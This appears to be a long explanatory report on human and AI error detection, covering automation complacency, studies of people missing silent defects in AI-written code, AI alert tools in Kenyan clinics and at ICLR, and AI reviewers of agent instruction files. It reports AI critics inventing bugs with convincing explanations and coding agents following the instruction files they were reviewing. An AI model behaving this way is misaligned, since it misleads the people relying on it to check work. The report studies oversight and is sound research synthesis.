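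After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference. Parasuraman and colleagues called the effect complacency, but people with three tasks may have been giving less attention to the one that seemed to need it least. The constant condition included a routine with low reliability, so predictability seems to have been enough to make people relax, even when the automation performed poorly.

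The related term automation bias refers to the tendency to accept an automated system's output or actions without enough checking. It can lead people to miss a problem the system failed to report, or to follow wrong advice. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects both experts and beginners and that training or instructions cannot prevent it.

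### Checks that could not have failed

People also miss common errors that they have time to look for. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed a set of automated tests in two, and contained a silent defect that the tests did not catch in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality. Before submitting the code, participants could read and edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

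One task was to add up each member's charges at a gym-like business, accounting for refunds and cancellations. The defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily have exposed it.

Dissanayake and colleagues had usable outcomes for 71 silent-defect tasks and traced how far each participant got.

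| Stage reached | Tasks | What happened to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Started with a silent defect | 71 | |
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 | 6 relied on the required tests alone |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 | 23 made only generic checks; 2 repaired the defect by another route |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 5 tested for a plausible but unrelated fault |
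| Recognised the defect | 30 | 5 had the evidence in front of them and misread it |
| Repaired it | 26 | 4 recognised the defect but did not fix it |

Including the two repairs by another route, participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%. In most cases where a defect went unfixed, the participant had checked something, but nothing relevant to the defect. Participants reran an example that already worked, or asked the agent to "check" the code without saying what to look for. These checks take time and feel like verification, but they would have given the same reassuring result whether or not the defect was there. One more successful participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters, tested that, and saw the code fail.

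Participants recognised at least 32 of the 71 defects, a hit rate of about 45%, and repaired 28 of those 32, a correction success rate of about 88%, so detection limited their performance more than correction did. The average depends heavily on the choice of defects, though. Nine of the 12 participants fixed the refund error, but only one fixed the timetable code, which wrongly merged back-to-back classes because it used a "less than or equal to" sign instead of a "less than" sign.

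The rarity of errors cannot explain these misses, because four of every six tasks began with faulty code. People might do worse in ordinary work, where an agent is usually right, or better, because they know their own code and would suffer the consequences of a bug. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to deserve more effort.

Participants usually did not know they had missed something. After 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher after successes. If participants had sent the cases they doubted to a colleague, the colleague would therefore have received few of the faulty ones.

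Time was a better guide to whether participants resolved the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they did and 5.8 minutes on the others, with a larger share of that time spent not typing (62% against 43%). Part of the extra time must have gone on the repair itself, so requiring everyone to spend 10 minutes would not necessarily produce the same result. Experience with Python also helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference.

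The experiment also offers a hint of how long people stay vigilant after a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This fits the idea that a failure makes people vigilant and a single success makes them relax again, though the second figure comes from just six people. It is also lower than the roughly 39% that participants fixed when the defect came before the round's visible failure, which is about the rate to expect if vigilance had merely returned to normal. Chance or the mix of tasks may therefore explain some of the drop, even though the difference remained significant after adjusting for task difficulty.

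### Errors with nothing to check against

Sometimes no check would help, because the checker has no more information than the system. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online experiment from 2021 in which 292 people, mostly students in Switzerland, predicted how American high school students had ranked in a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background, and received a prediction from a statistical model or from another person. One group had to submit the prediction unchanged, while the remaining 184 participants could adjust it.

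These people adjusted 63% of the predictions and made the results slightly worse. The average prediction was 18.0 percentiles from the truth when people could adjust it and 17.4 when they could not. They adjusted predictions with large errors (at least 26 percentiles) slightly less often than the others, 60% of the time compared with 64%. When they did adjust, they also made smaller changes to the predictions with large errors, moving them by 9.6 percentiles on average, compared with 11.3 for the others.

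Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors failed as an "emergency brake", but the task made that failure likely. Participants saw the same nine facts about each student that the model used. A large error will often have meant that a student did far better or worse than those facts suggested, which participants had no way to see. A SNAP reviewer is in the same position when an applicant never mentioned a second job. Participants also received no feedback to learn from during the experiment. The experiment is good evidence against adding a person who can only second-guess the system, but it provides little evidence about a reviewer who can check further information, such as a pay stub.

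### Disagreeing without revising

A person can also suspect an error and leave the record as it is. In the *EduPanel* study, 12 experts first scored 12 teaching videos on ten criteria without help. They then saw the AI system's score and reasons for each criterion, rated how far they agreed, and could revise their own score. The instructions told them to verify the AI's scores and not copy them, but did not mention that errors had been planted.

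The experts' agreement averaged 2.73 out of 5 for the 26 planted errors and 3.85 for correct scores. If one picked a planted error and a correct score at random, the experts would have agreed less with the planted error 77% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. They caught planted errors 44% of the time overall, and did somewhat better with undeserved praise (51%) than with undeserved criticism (40%).

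Yet the experts revised their own scores about as often when the AI's score was a planted error (21%) as when it was correct (17%). *EduPanel* presents this as a gap between detection and revision. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experts could revise only their own earlier scores, not the AI's. An expert who had scored a video correctly and then saw a false AI score should have changed nothing. The experiment does show that counting revisions is a poor way to count detected errors. An organisation that logged only edits would have missed most of the experts' doubts, while their agreement ratings would have shown which scores to check again.

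### Wrong additions and missing items

The kind of error an AI system makes affects how much work a person needs to find and fix it. A person can see a wrongly added item on the screen and judge it, but has to search for a missing one. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023) tested which kind of error professional annotators handle better. The annotators drew boxes around faces in videos so that software could blur the faces. Missing a face in a single frame could reveal somebody's identity.

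The 78 annotators formed three groups. One worked without AI, one reviewed boxes from a "restrained" AI that marked only faces it detected with high confidence, and one reviewed boxes from a "zealous" AI that also marked very doubtful detections. Annotating a 30-second video took an average of 1.05 hours without AI, 0.91 hours with the restrained AI and 0.73 hours with the zealous one. The zealous group also found a larger share of the faces than the restrained group, but the two groups did equally well on a score that accounts for both missed faces and false boxes.

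The annotation tool explains much of this. An annotator needed only two clicks to delete a box that followed a lamp through the whole video. To add a missing face, they had to draw a box and adjust its position and size as the face moved, possibly in hundreds of frames. As an invented example, if deleting a false box takes 10 seconds and adding a missing face takes three minutes, the AI can propose up to 18 false boxes for each extra real face it finds without adding to the annotator's total time.

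Some of the zealous system's advantage in this comparison may come from extra refinement. Xu and colleagues had refined it after watching annotators work, while the restrained system used a standard tracking method made for fully automatic use. For example, the zealous system deleted any track shorter than 10 frames, even though some of these were real faces, because annotators found it quicker to box a face from scratch than to fill the gaps between scattered boxes.

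An added box that is wrong from start to finish takes two clicks to fix, but one that drifts on and off a face was among the most time-consuming errors in the study. Xu and colleagues suggest that the best setting could reverse in tasks where false additions take more work to correct, though they did not test such a task. One might be using an AI system to list a household's sources of income. If the system invents a job, a reviewer may have to telephone an employer to establish that the job does not exist. If it leaves out a job whose pay stub is in the file, the reviewer can see that the stub has no matching entry. A restrained system would suit this reviewer better, at least for income that the file documents.

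The annotators then did 12 more videos without AI. Those who had worked with the restrained AI were slower than both other groups, mainly because of the less experienced annotators, and found a smaller share of the faces than those who had worked with the zealous AI. Xu and colleagues suspect that they had come to accept a lower standard after weeks of reviewing videos with missing boxes. If so, a system's typical errors can affect what its checkers regard as an error.

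### Remedies that leave detection to the person

Warnings are easy to add, but people who were warned in *Looks Fine to Me* and the EduPanel study still missed more than half of the planted errors. Other remedies change what people expect, what they have to do before seeing the AI's answer, or how many people check it.

**Seeded errors.** An organisation can mix known errors into real work and tell people afterwards whether they caught them. Becker and colleagues tried this in four visual search experiments, in which people looked for letters such as a T among Ls. In the first, 10% of 250 real displays contained a target, and the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained one. After each extra display, a red circle showed where the target was. Seeding raised the detection of real targets in every experiment, for example from 68.0% to 75.6% in one that tracked eye movements,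 and false alarms stayed rare.

The eye tracking suggests that seeding worked by getting people to look out for the features of the seeded targets. With seeding, people were more likely to look at the target, but once they had looked at it they were not significantly better at recognising it. This also limits the method. When people searched for both Ts and Os and all the seeded targets were of one kind, detection of the other kind did not improve. A reviewer who has caught many planted digit swaps may therefore be no better at noticing that take-home pay has been entered in the field for gross pay.

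Seeding also adds work. In the first experiment, the seeded displays made up a sixth of the work and raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. A benefits office that copied these proportions would have reviewers spend a sixth of their time on fake cases, and would have to make sure that none of them led to a payment.

Other results are less favourable. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection. Those bursts also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Participants in Becker and colleagues' experiments made so few false alarms that the researchers could not calculate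 whether seeding improved discrimination or only made people more willing to report a target. If it only made them more willing, the value of seeding would depend on how well the corrector handles extra false flags.

Airports already use seeding. Many countries require a system that projects images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and notifies the screener when they have spotted one. Becker and colleagues cite research that found higher detection rates at airports that adopted the system than at airports that did not. The two groups of airports may differ in other ways, and data on the system's performance are classified.

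**Feedback.** In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants saw their results after the first round of three tasks. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in that round and 18 of 35 in the second. They checked no more often in the second round, but they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. Their confidence hardly changed. Dissanayake and colleagues had no group that went without feedback, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement.

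It is also unclear what participants learned from the feedback. One said that failing a task had made them suspect "a trap in the questions", which suggests they learned how common errors are, not how to find them. Similarly, in the last visual search experiment, seeding targets without feedback improved detection of the frequent kind, probably because people came to expect it. Feedback helped mainly with the rarer kind. In an office where 1% of entries are wrong, accurate feedback would mostly confirm that there had been nothing to find, and could make reviewers less watchful. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026) reports that Schwark and colleagues avoided this problem in the laboratory by falsely telling people that they had missed targets. This improved detection, but an employer could hardly do it for long without losing the reviewers' trust.

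**Independent judgement.** A system can make people commit to an answer before it reveals its own. Researchers call this and similar techniques cognitive forcing. Dissanayake and colleagues cite Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who reported in 2021 that such techniques can reduce overreliance on AI. But a person who trusts the AI less may also reject more of its correct answers, so reducing overreliance does not necessarily improve error detection. Campagner and colleagues studied clinicians who made a diagnosis before they saw the AI's. These clinicians often kept their diagnosis when it was wrong and the AI's was right. The EduPanel experts also scored every video beforehand, but there was no comparison group to show whether this helped them.

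Full independent judgement also means doing the work twice, which removes much of the reason for using AI. A less laborious version would ask the reviewer to write down, before seeing the output, what could be wrong with it and what result would reveal the fault. This targets the stage where participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed the most defects, but its benefit is a conjecture because the study did not test any such remedy.

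Evidence is mixed on whether adding a second reader reduces misses. Kunar and colleagues found that working in pairs reduced misses in a laboratory mammogram task, as *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports, but Wolfe and colleagues found no benefit in theirs. The formula for correlated misses suggests one reason for caution, since two people with the same expectations tend to overlook the same things. Menneer and colleagues found fewer misses when different people searched for different types of target than when one person searched for all of them. A benefits office could similarly have one reviewer check only wages and another only household members.

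Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item that most resembled a target, instead of asking whether a target was present, and the low-prevalence effect disappeared. But people then flag something in every display, so someone has to decide which flagged items are actual targets. When Gillies and Kosovicheva added that decision as a further step, the effect came back.

Several plausible ideas have failed more clearly. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* (2017) reports six experiments in which researchers showed people where they had or had not looked. The feedback helped in only one experiment, and a near-exact repeat of it found no benefit. Making people wait before they respond did not remove the low-prevalence effect. Both measures give people more opportunity to search but don't tell them what to search for.

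Removing distractions has better support, since people in the 1993 flight simulator detected failures very efficiently when they had no other task. But those failures were malfunctions in a system they were watching. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* also had one task at a time, but they passed most of the silent defects.

None of these remedies supplies knowledge that the checker lacks. One of the EduPanel videos wrongly placed DNA replication in prophase I, a stage of meiosis. It happens earlier, in interphase. All 12 experts initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, whereas the AI system flagged the mistake. One expert commented that they did not know enough biology to judge the explanation.

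## AI finding errors for people to correct

An AI system flagged a mistake about DNA replication that 12 experts had all accepted. Giving detection to AI is attractive because software can read every item and doesn't become less thorough at the end of a shift or after many correct entries. People then have to review only the items it flags. How well this works depends on how many of those items are actually errors and on what people do with the flags.

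### The share of flags that are real

The AI system scores every item and flags those above its threshold. A person checks each flagged item and either corrects it or dismisses the flag. Items below the threshold go through without a person reading them.

Real flags make up a share *ph* of all items and false flags a share (1 − *p*)*f*, so the share of flags that are real, which engineers call precision, is:

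*ph* / [*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

The AI detector in the invented office flags 90% of wrong items and 10% of right ones. If 1% of items are wrong, then in 1,000 items it flags 9 of the 10 wrong ones and 99 of the 990 right ones, so only about 8% of the items it flags are wrong. If 0.1% of items are wrong, fewer than 1% of the items it flags are.

It is easier to see what is going on if one divides real flags by false ones:

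real flags / false flags = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (*h* / *f*)

The odds that a flagged item is wrong equal the odds of an error in the work multiplied by the ratio of the detector's hit rate to its false alarm rate. If 10 of 1,000 items are wrong, the odds of an error are 1 to 99, and a detector whose hit rate is nine times its false alarm rate raises them to 1 to 11 for flagged items. For half of its flags to be real, its hit rate would have to be 99 times its false alarm rate. Without getting better at telling wrong items from right ones, the detector could reach that ratio only by raising its threshold until it caught about half of the errors. It would then flag roughly 5 of the 10 wrong items and 5 of the 990 right ones.

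Low precision is not always a reason to raise the threshold. Let *q* be the chance that a particular item is wrong, given its score. With the costs used earlier (*k* for handling a flag, *M* for an error that remains, *S* for a right item that the corrector spoils), a flag is worth raising if:

*q* > (*k* + *dS*) / (*cM* + *dS*)

Suppose that a flag takes five minutes to handle, that an error of either kind is as bad as losing an hour, and that the corrector is the person from the invented office (*c* = 0.8, *d* = 0.05). The system should then flag anything with more than about a 16% chance of being wrong. If errors are ten times as bad, the threshold falls to about 7%. A well-set system can therefore raise many false flags.

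This calculation is weak because it treats *c* as fixed. A reviewer who has found 11 of the last 12 flags to be false has good reason to expect the next one to be false too, and may start dismissing flags unread. If reviewers skip half of the flags at random, the AI's effective hit rate falls from 90% to 45%, which is less than the 50% that the person in the invented office catches unaided.

### Alerts that people don't act on

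*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, to avoid what clinicians call alert fatigue. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship and treat almost everything. AI Consult, a tool that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, checks the electronic record while the clinical officer fills it in.

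Each time the clinician moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medication, the tool returns a colour. Green appears as a tick and needs no response. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician may open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they don't have to change the record. In effect, the tool has two thresholds, and only the stricter one interrupts the clinician.

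Penda set these thresholds by writing definitions and examples into the model's instructions. In early tests, the tool raised red alerts whenever part of a patient's history was missing. The alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required clinicians to drastically change how they took notes, so Penda relaxed that rule and kept red for more serious gaps such as missing vital signs. The tests also revealed a loop in which acknowledging one red alert made the tool check a half-written note, which produced another red alert.

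The timing of the check also mattered. Penda first considered running it when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Clinicians had to ask an earlier version of the tool for advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits.

To see whether clinicians acted on the alerts, Penda counted the visits in which the tool's last response in any category was still red. The tool also ran silently during visits with clinicians who didn't have access to it, so Penda could compare the two groups. At the start of the roll-out, the rate was 35–40% in both, so the alerts were changing very little.

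Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good, so false alarms don't explain well why clinicians left them unresolved. Some alerts had arrived too late because the system was slow, and some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines. Penda made the tool faster, coached clinicians to write notes during the visit, and showed each of them how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. That rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

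A later trial at the same network produced the most direct figures on overrides. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts and how clinicians responded to them.

| Experts' view of the advice | Alerts | Clinician's response | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 | Followed it fully | 195 |
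| Neutral | 40 | Followed part of it | 573 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | Did not follow it | 232 |

Clinicians rejected 23% of the alerts outright, although the experts objected to only 4%. The experts also judged the clinician's decision about the advice unjustified in 716 cases. Even if those include all 232 rejections, clinicians had followed some or all of the advice in at least 484 of the cases. A hospital that counted only rejections would miss most of the decisions the experts judged unjustified.

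Some of the rejections may have been sensible, since the clinician could see the patient while the experts worked only from the record. One clinician in the 2025 study complained that the tool flagged injections even when the notes recorded that the patient could not keep medication down.

The precision of the alerts also depends on what counts as an error. In the 2025 study, independent physicians rated a sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table gives the share of visits in which they found a clinically meaningful error, grouped by the tool's final colour for that category.

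| Final colour | History | Tests ordered | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33% | 29% | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 23% | 33% | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 15% | 31% | 21% | 34% |

By this measure, fewer than half of the diagnoses left in red were wrong, and about a fifth of the green ones were. The colour did not help identify errors in the choice of tests. These figures look much worse than the experts' 92% approval of red alerts, but they measure something different, because an alert can be right that a note is incomplete even when the diagnosis is correct. The table also leaves out alerts that clinicians had already resolved. The physicians' ratings were also inconsistent. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance.

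### Better records, similar patients

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given half of the clinicians at each clinic access to AI Consult. In the main period of the study, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. Errors were common in these visits, which makes AI error detection easier.

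The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which was not statistically significant, and 13% after Penda began coaching. The underlying model was the same throughout. Penda was still adjusting the prompts and speeding up the tool during the first month, so the improvement can't all be credited to coaching, but the comparison suggests that much of the benefit depended on getting clinicians to see and use the flags.

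Clinicians with the tool may also have learned from it. The share of their visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, while the other group's share stayed at 45–50%. But they may only have learned to write notes that triggered fewer alerts. Their notes grew longer, and GPT-4.1's ratings of the visits showed a larger drop in treatment errors (22%) than physicians' ratings did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that notes written for one language model may have received better ratings from another. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

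In follow-up calls, which only about 40% of patients answered, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Agweyu and colleagues ran the later trial to settle this. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and followed 9,691 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an uncertainty range of 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reverses the direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for instance, had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the group without it.

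The best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit over two weeks but not a small one.

The records did improve with the tool. In 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But no more patients recovered, partly because about 98% of the control group avoided treatment failure anyway, which left little room for improvement. Many errors in the record concern illnesses that clear up whatever the clinician prescribes, and a better plan doesn't help a patient who doesn't follow it. The trial also added no incentives for clinicians to use the tool, unlike the 2025 study.

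A two-week average can also hide a rare but important catch. Njeri, a Penda clinician, told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have sent a child home if the tool had not prompted her to look again. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. One case is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

The 12 safety reports filed during the 2025 study show some of the ways the arrangement can fail. In three reports from the group without access, the tool had silently raised red alerts that might have prevented the lapse. One of these patients, a young adult with chest pain, died. In three reports from the group with access, the tool raised a useful alert but the harm happened anyway. One of these patients, an infant with low oxygen, died during the first month, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen. In three more reports, the tool failed to suggest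 a safer alternative, and in another three, the record lacked necessary details or the patient left early. None of the reports attributed harm to the tool's advice.

It is unclear whether the tool takes more of clinicians' time. Visits in the 2025 study took a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without, and the gap was widest in visits that triggered many checks. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. The model cost about four US cents per patient.

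### Feedback on peer reviews

A reviewer of a scientific paper has more time than a clinician and can ignore a flag without consequence. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised study at ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference. An AI system read each selected review about an hour after the reviewer submitted it, and looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It then posted private suggestions that the reviewer could use or ignore.

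The system had several filters against false alarms. Two copies of a language model drafted suggestions, a third merged them, and a fourth removed those that were wrong or nitpicking. Automated tests then checked the final version and blocked the feedback for 829 reviews. The system found nothing that needed feedback in another 2,692. It could comment on a misunderstanding only if it was certain and could quote the passage that proved the reviewer wrong, so it rarely did, and almost all of its feedback asked reviewers to be more specific. This strictness presumably avoided many false corrections but also caused the system to miss errors that authors care about, though the study did not measure how many.

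Reviewers revised 5,031 of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback (26.6%), compared with 2,103 of 22,364 in the control group (9.4%). The first figure excludes reviews that the researchers selected for feedback but that received none. Even if reviewers had revised none of those, the rate for all selected reviews would be 22%, so the feedback caused many revisions.

But reviewers took up only about 18% of the system's 69,836 suggestions, according to a language model that compared versions of the reviews. Those who revised their reviews used about two thirds of the suggestions they received. Reviewers took up a larger share when they received fewer suggestions. They may have given each one more attention, but reviews with few problems could also have been easier to fix. Reviewers who submitted early revised more often than those who submitted near the deadline.

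Two researchers compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases. The sample included only reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result shows that the suggestions helped when people used them, but the average review may have improved less. Reviews selected for feedback grew by an average of only 14 words more than those in the control group.

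The feedback had small effects on the later stages of review. Authors' replies were 6% longer, and reviewers' answers to them were 5.5% longer. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that was not statistically significant. The acceptance rate is a poor measure of success because a clearer review can help get a weak paper rejected as well as a strong one accepted. Testing whether the feedback improved decisions would require an independent judgement of which papers deserved acceptance.

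Another conference, ICML, moved the check earlier by offering authors AI feedback on their own papers before submission in 2026. According to its retrospective, the programme helped authors close theoretical gaps and run new experiments before the experts saw the paper. Authors are better placed than reviewers to correct the errors AI finds, since only authors can revise the paper.

### AI critics for AI output

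The same arrangement can help people check other AI systems. Developers train many language models on people's ratings of their answers, and this works badly when the raters overlook faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) therefore trained models at OpenAI, which became known as CriticGPT, to write comments that point out problems in code.

People preferred the AI critics' comments to human ones in 63% of cases when the code contained errors that a model had made naturally. The critics also caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code, and they found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless.

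The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. A false alarm with a fluent explanation is worse than one without an explanation because it can persuade a person to change working code, raising the damage rate as well as the false alarm rate. When contractors worked with a critic, the pair caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, so the person helped mainly by filtering out the critic's false alarms.

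Newer results on code vary widely. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) cites one benchmark on which single tools find 20–32% of the issues and four tools together find 41.5%, and another on which the best tool scores 73–77%. On a third, tools that catch many problems have a precision near 5%, so a developer reads about 20 comments for each real problem. One company reports a precision of about 75% for its own tool. These numbers depend on the threshold and on which complaints the evaluators accept as real, so a hit rate quoted without a precision is a poor guide to whether developers will keep reading the comments.

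### What AI reviewers miss

Yang and colleagues studied the instruction files that programmers write for AI coding agents. Such a file might specify which commands an agent should run and which folders it must not touch. A wrong line can change everything the agent does in a project. Unlike code, these files have no tests, and no program can check whether a rule is true, up to date or necessary.

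Yang and colleagues collected 2,870 proposed changes that edited these files and had received at least one comment from someone other than the author. In 71.9% of them, nobody made a substantive comment about the instructions. Reviewers often discussed the code in the same proposal but not the file.

People and AI systems both reviewed 446 of the changes, and 139 of these contained an AI-written instruction file. In 109 of those 139 (78%), the AI reviewer missed at least one substantive concern that a person caught. This is a good reason to keep the human reviewer, but the 78% isn't a miss rate, because any two reviewers will raise different points and a person who reads the AI's comments first has no reason to repeat them. The figure also leaves out concerns that the AI caught and the person missed.

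The two did concentrate on different things. Each percentage below is a share of that group's comments on the instruction files.

| Concern | People | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Something the agent needs is missing | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| A stated fact is wrong | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| The rule is trivial or of little value | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| The rule should not exist | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| The text conflicts with another rule or file | 4.5% | 11.6% |
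| Spelling, formatting or layout | 2.8% | 19.0% |

A further 39.5% of the AI reviewers' comments were walkthroughs, which summarised the change without judging it. Although walkthroughs are not false alarms, people have to read past them to find the warnings, and a walkthrough can make an unreviewed file look reviewed.

The comments a tool makes in real use reflect what its makers told it to look for, so Yang and colleagues also ran a test. They gave three coding agents the full project as it stood at the time of review and counted how many of 1,912 concerns raised by people each agent also raised. OpenCode found 3.9%, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%. Together they found 6.9%. The agents were slightly better at finding broken commands and outdated facts, but none found any of the 38 references to things that had never existed in the project.

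Some of the misses also included misleading feedback. In one case, people had objected that a file referred to a folder that did not exist, and OpenCode praised the file's folder structure. In another, Codex and Claude Code both objected to a correct statement that Java 21 was the latest version with long-term support, and named Java 25 instead. Yang and colleagues call this a fabrication, but Java 25 did become a long-term support version in September 2025, so the agents may have judged an old file by newer facts. Either way, a reviewer who took the two agents' agreement as confirmation would have been misled.

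Yang and colleagues conclude that the task, rather than the models, limits performance, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. Agents got credit only for raising the same concerns as a person, so they got none for valid concerns that nobody had raised, and there is no figure for how often a second person would have matched the first. The researchers also switched off web access and trimmed the project's history to stop the agents from finding the answers. This was necessary, but people who work on a project use their memory of its history to judge whether a rule is out of date. A third of Codex's reviews were dismissals of under 600 characters, which suggests a lack of effort that different instructions might fix. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic had also both released models newer than those tested.

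One cause would remain even with a stronger model. Coding agents automatically load a project's instruction files, so an agent reviewing one may also be following it. In several cases, the agents followed the rules they were supposed to question.

For now, a project in which people read only what the AI flags would probably miss most concerns about whether a rule is needed or complete. It would be safer to have the AI check for typos, broken links and contradictions, and have a person read the whole file for other problems.

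AI systems have also had trouble with judgements that experts find hard. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. A model that could spot a weak proposal would save researchers months of work on it. Four experienced researchers scored the proposals for each research question, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals with a clear, high-confidence difference in score.

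The best model in August, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, and almost all of the models were indistinguishable from guessing.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each one answered it. The researchers' judgments, which served as the standard, were also inconsistent, with estimated agreement of only 53% before discussion. Agreement reached 77% only after discussion and the selection of confident, clear-cut cases. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about the close calls on which researchers would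 most want a second opinion.

Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol were among the best performers on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance here, so they are poorly suited to screening proposals. But Baig and colleagues think future models could match researchers.

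## People pointing out errors for AI to repair

A language model that ranks research proposals no better than chance can still rewrite one in seconds once a researcher says what is wrong with it. People can therefore point out errors and leave the repair to AI. A reader can often tell that a paragraph is confusing or that a plot looks wrong without being able to write a better paragraph or find the faulty line of code, and an AI system can easily produce a new version. This only helps with errors that people notice, and they miss many that leave no visible sign.

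### When asking for a repair saves work

Suppose a person needs *t* minutes to describe a fault, *v* minutes to check the AI's new version and *b* minutes to repair the fault by hand. The person asks the AI once and does the repair by hand if the AI fails. With correction success *c*, the expected time is *t* + *v* + (1 − *c*)*b*, so asking first saves time if:

*t* + *v* < *cb*

A caseworker who finds a wrong wage should retype it, because describing the mistake to the AI would take longer. Suppose instead that a repair takes 20 minutes by hand, while describing the error to the AI takes one minute and checking its repair takes five. Asking the AI then saves time on average if it succeeds more than 30% of the time. This assumes that the check always reveals a failed repair and that repair by hand always works.

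The checking time is easy to underestimate. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who used AI coding agents at work, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Developers felt they had to review all the code again after each fix, because the agent might have changed other parts of it. If checking takes 15 minutes instead of five, the AI in the example has to succeed more than 80% of the time. Some developers split their work into small pieces partly because a small task limits how much code a fix can touch.

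Repairing AI-written work by hand can also take longer than expected. One developer who only wanted to change a font size spent "quite a bit of time" understanding the code, because the agent had written it. Being unfamiliar with the code makes asking the AI for a repair more attractive, but it also makes the repair harder to check.

If the first attempt fails, the same condition applies to asking again, but the chance of success is probably lower, since the failure suggests that the fault is hard to fix or was poorly described. *Human Oversight and Overload* (Garousi, 2026) advises developers to limit the number of rounds and then edit by hand. This advice is sensible, though it is based on the experience of project teams and not on a measured comparison.

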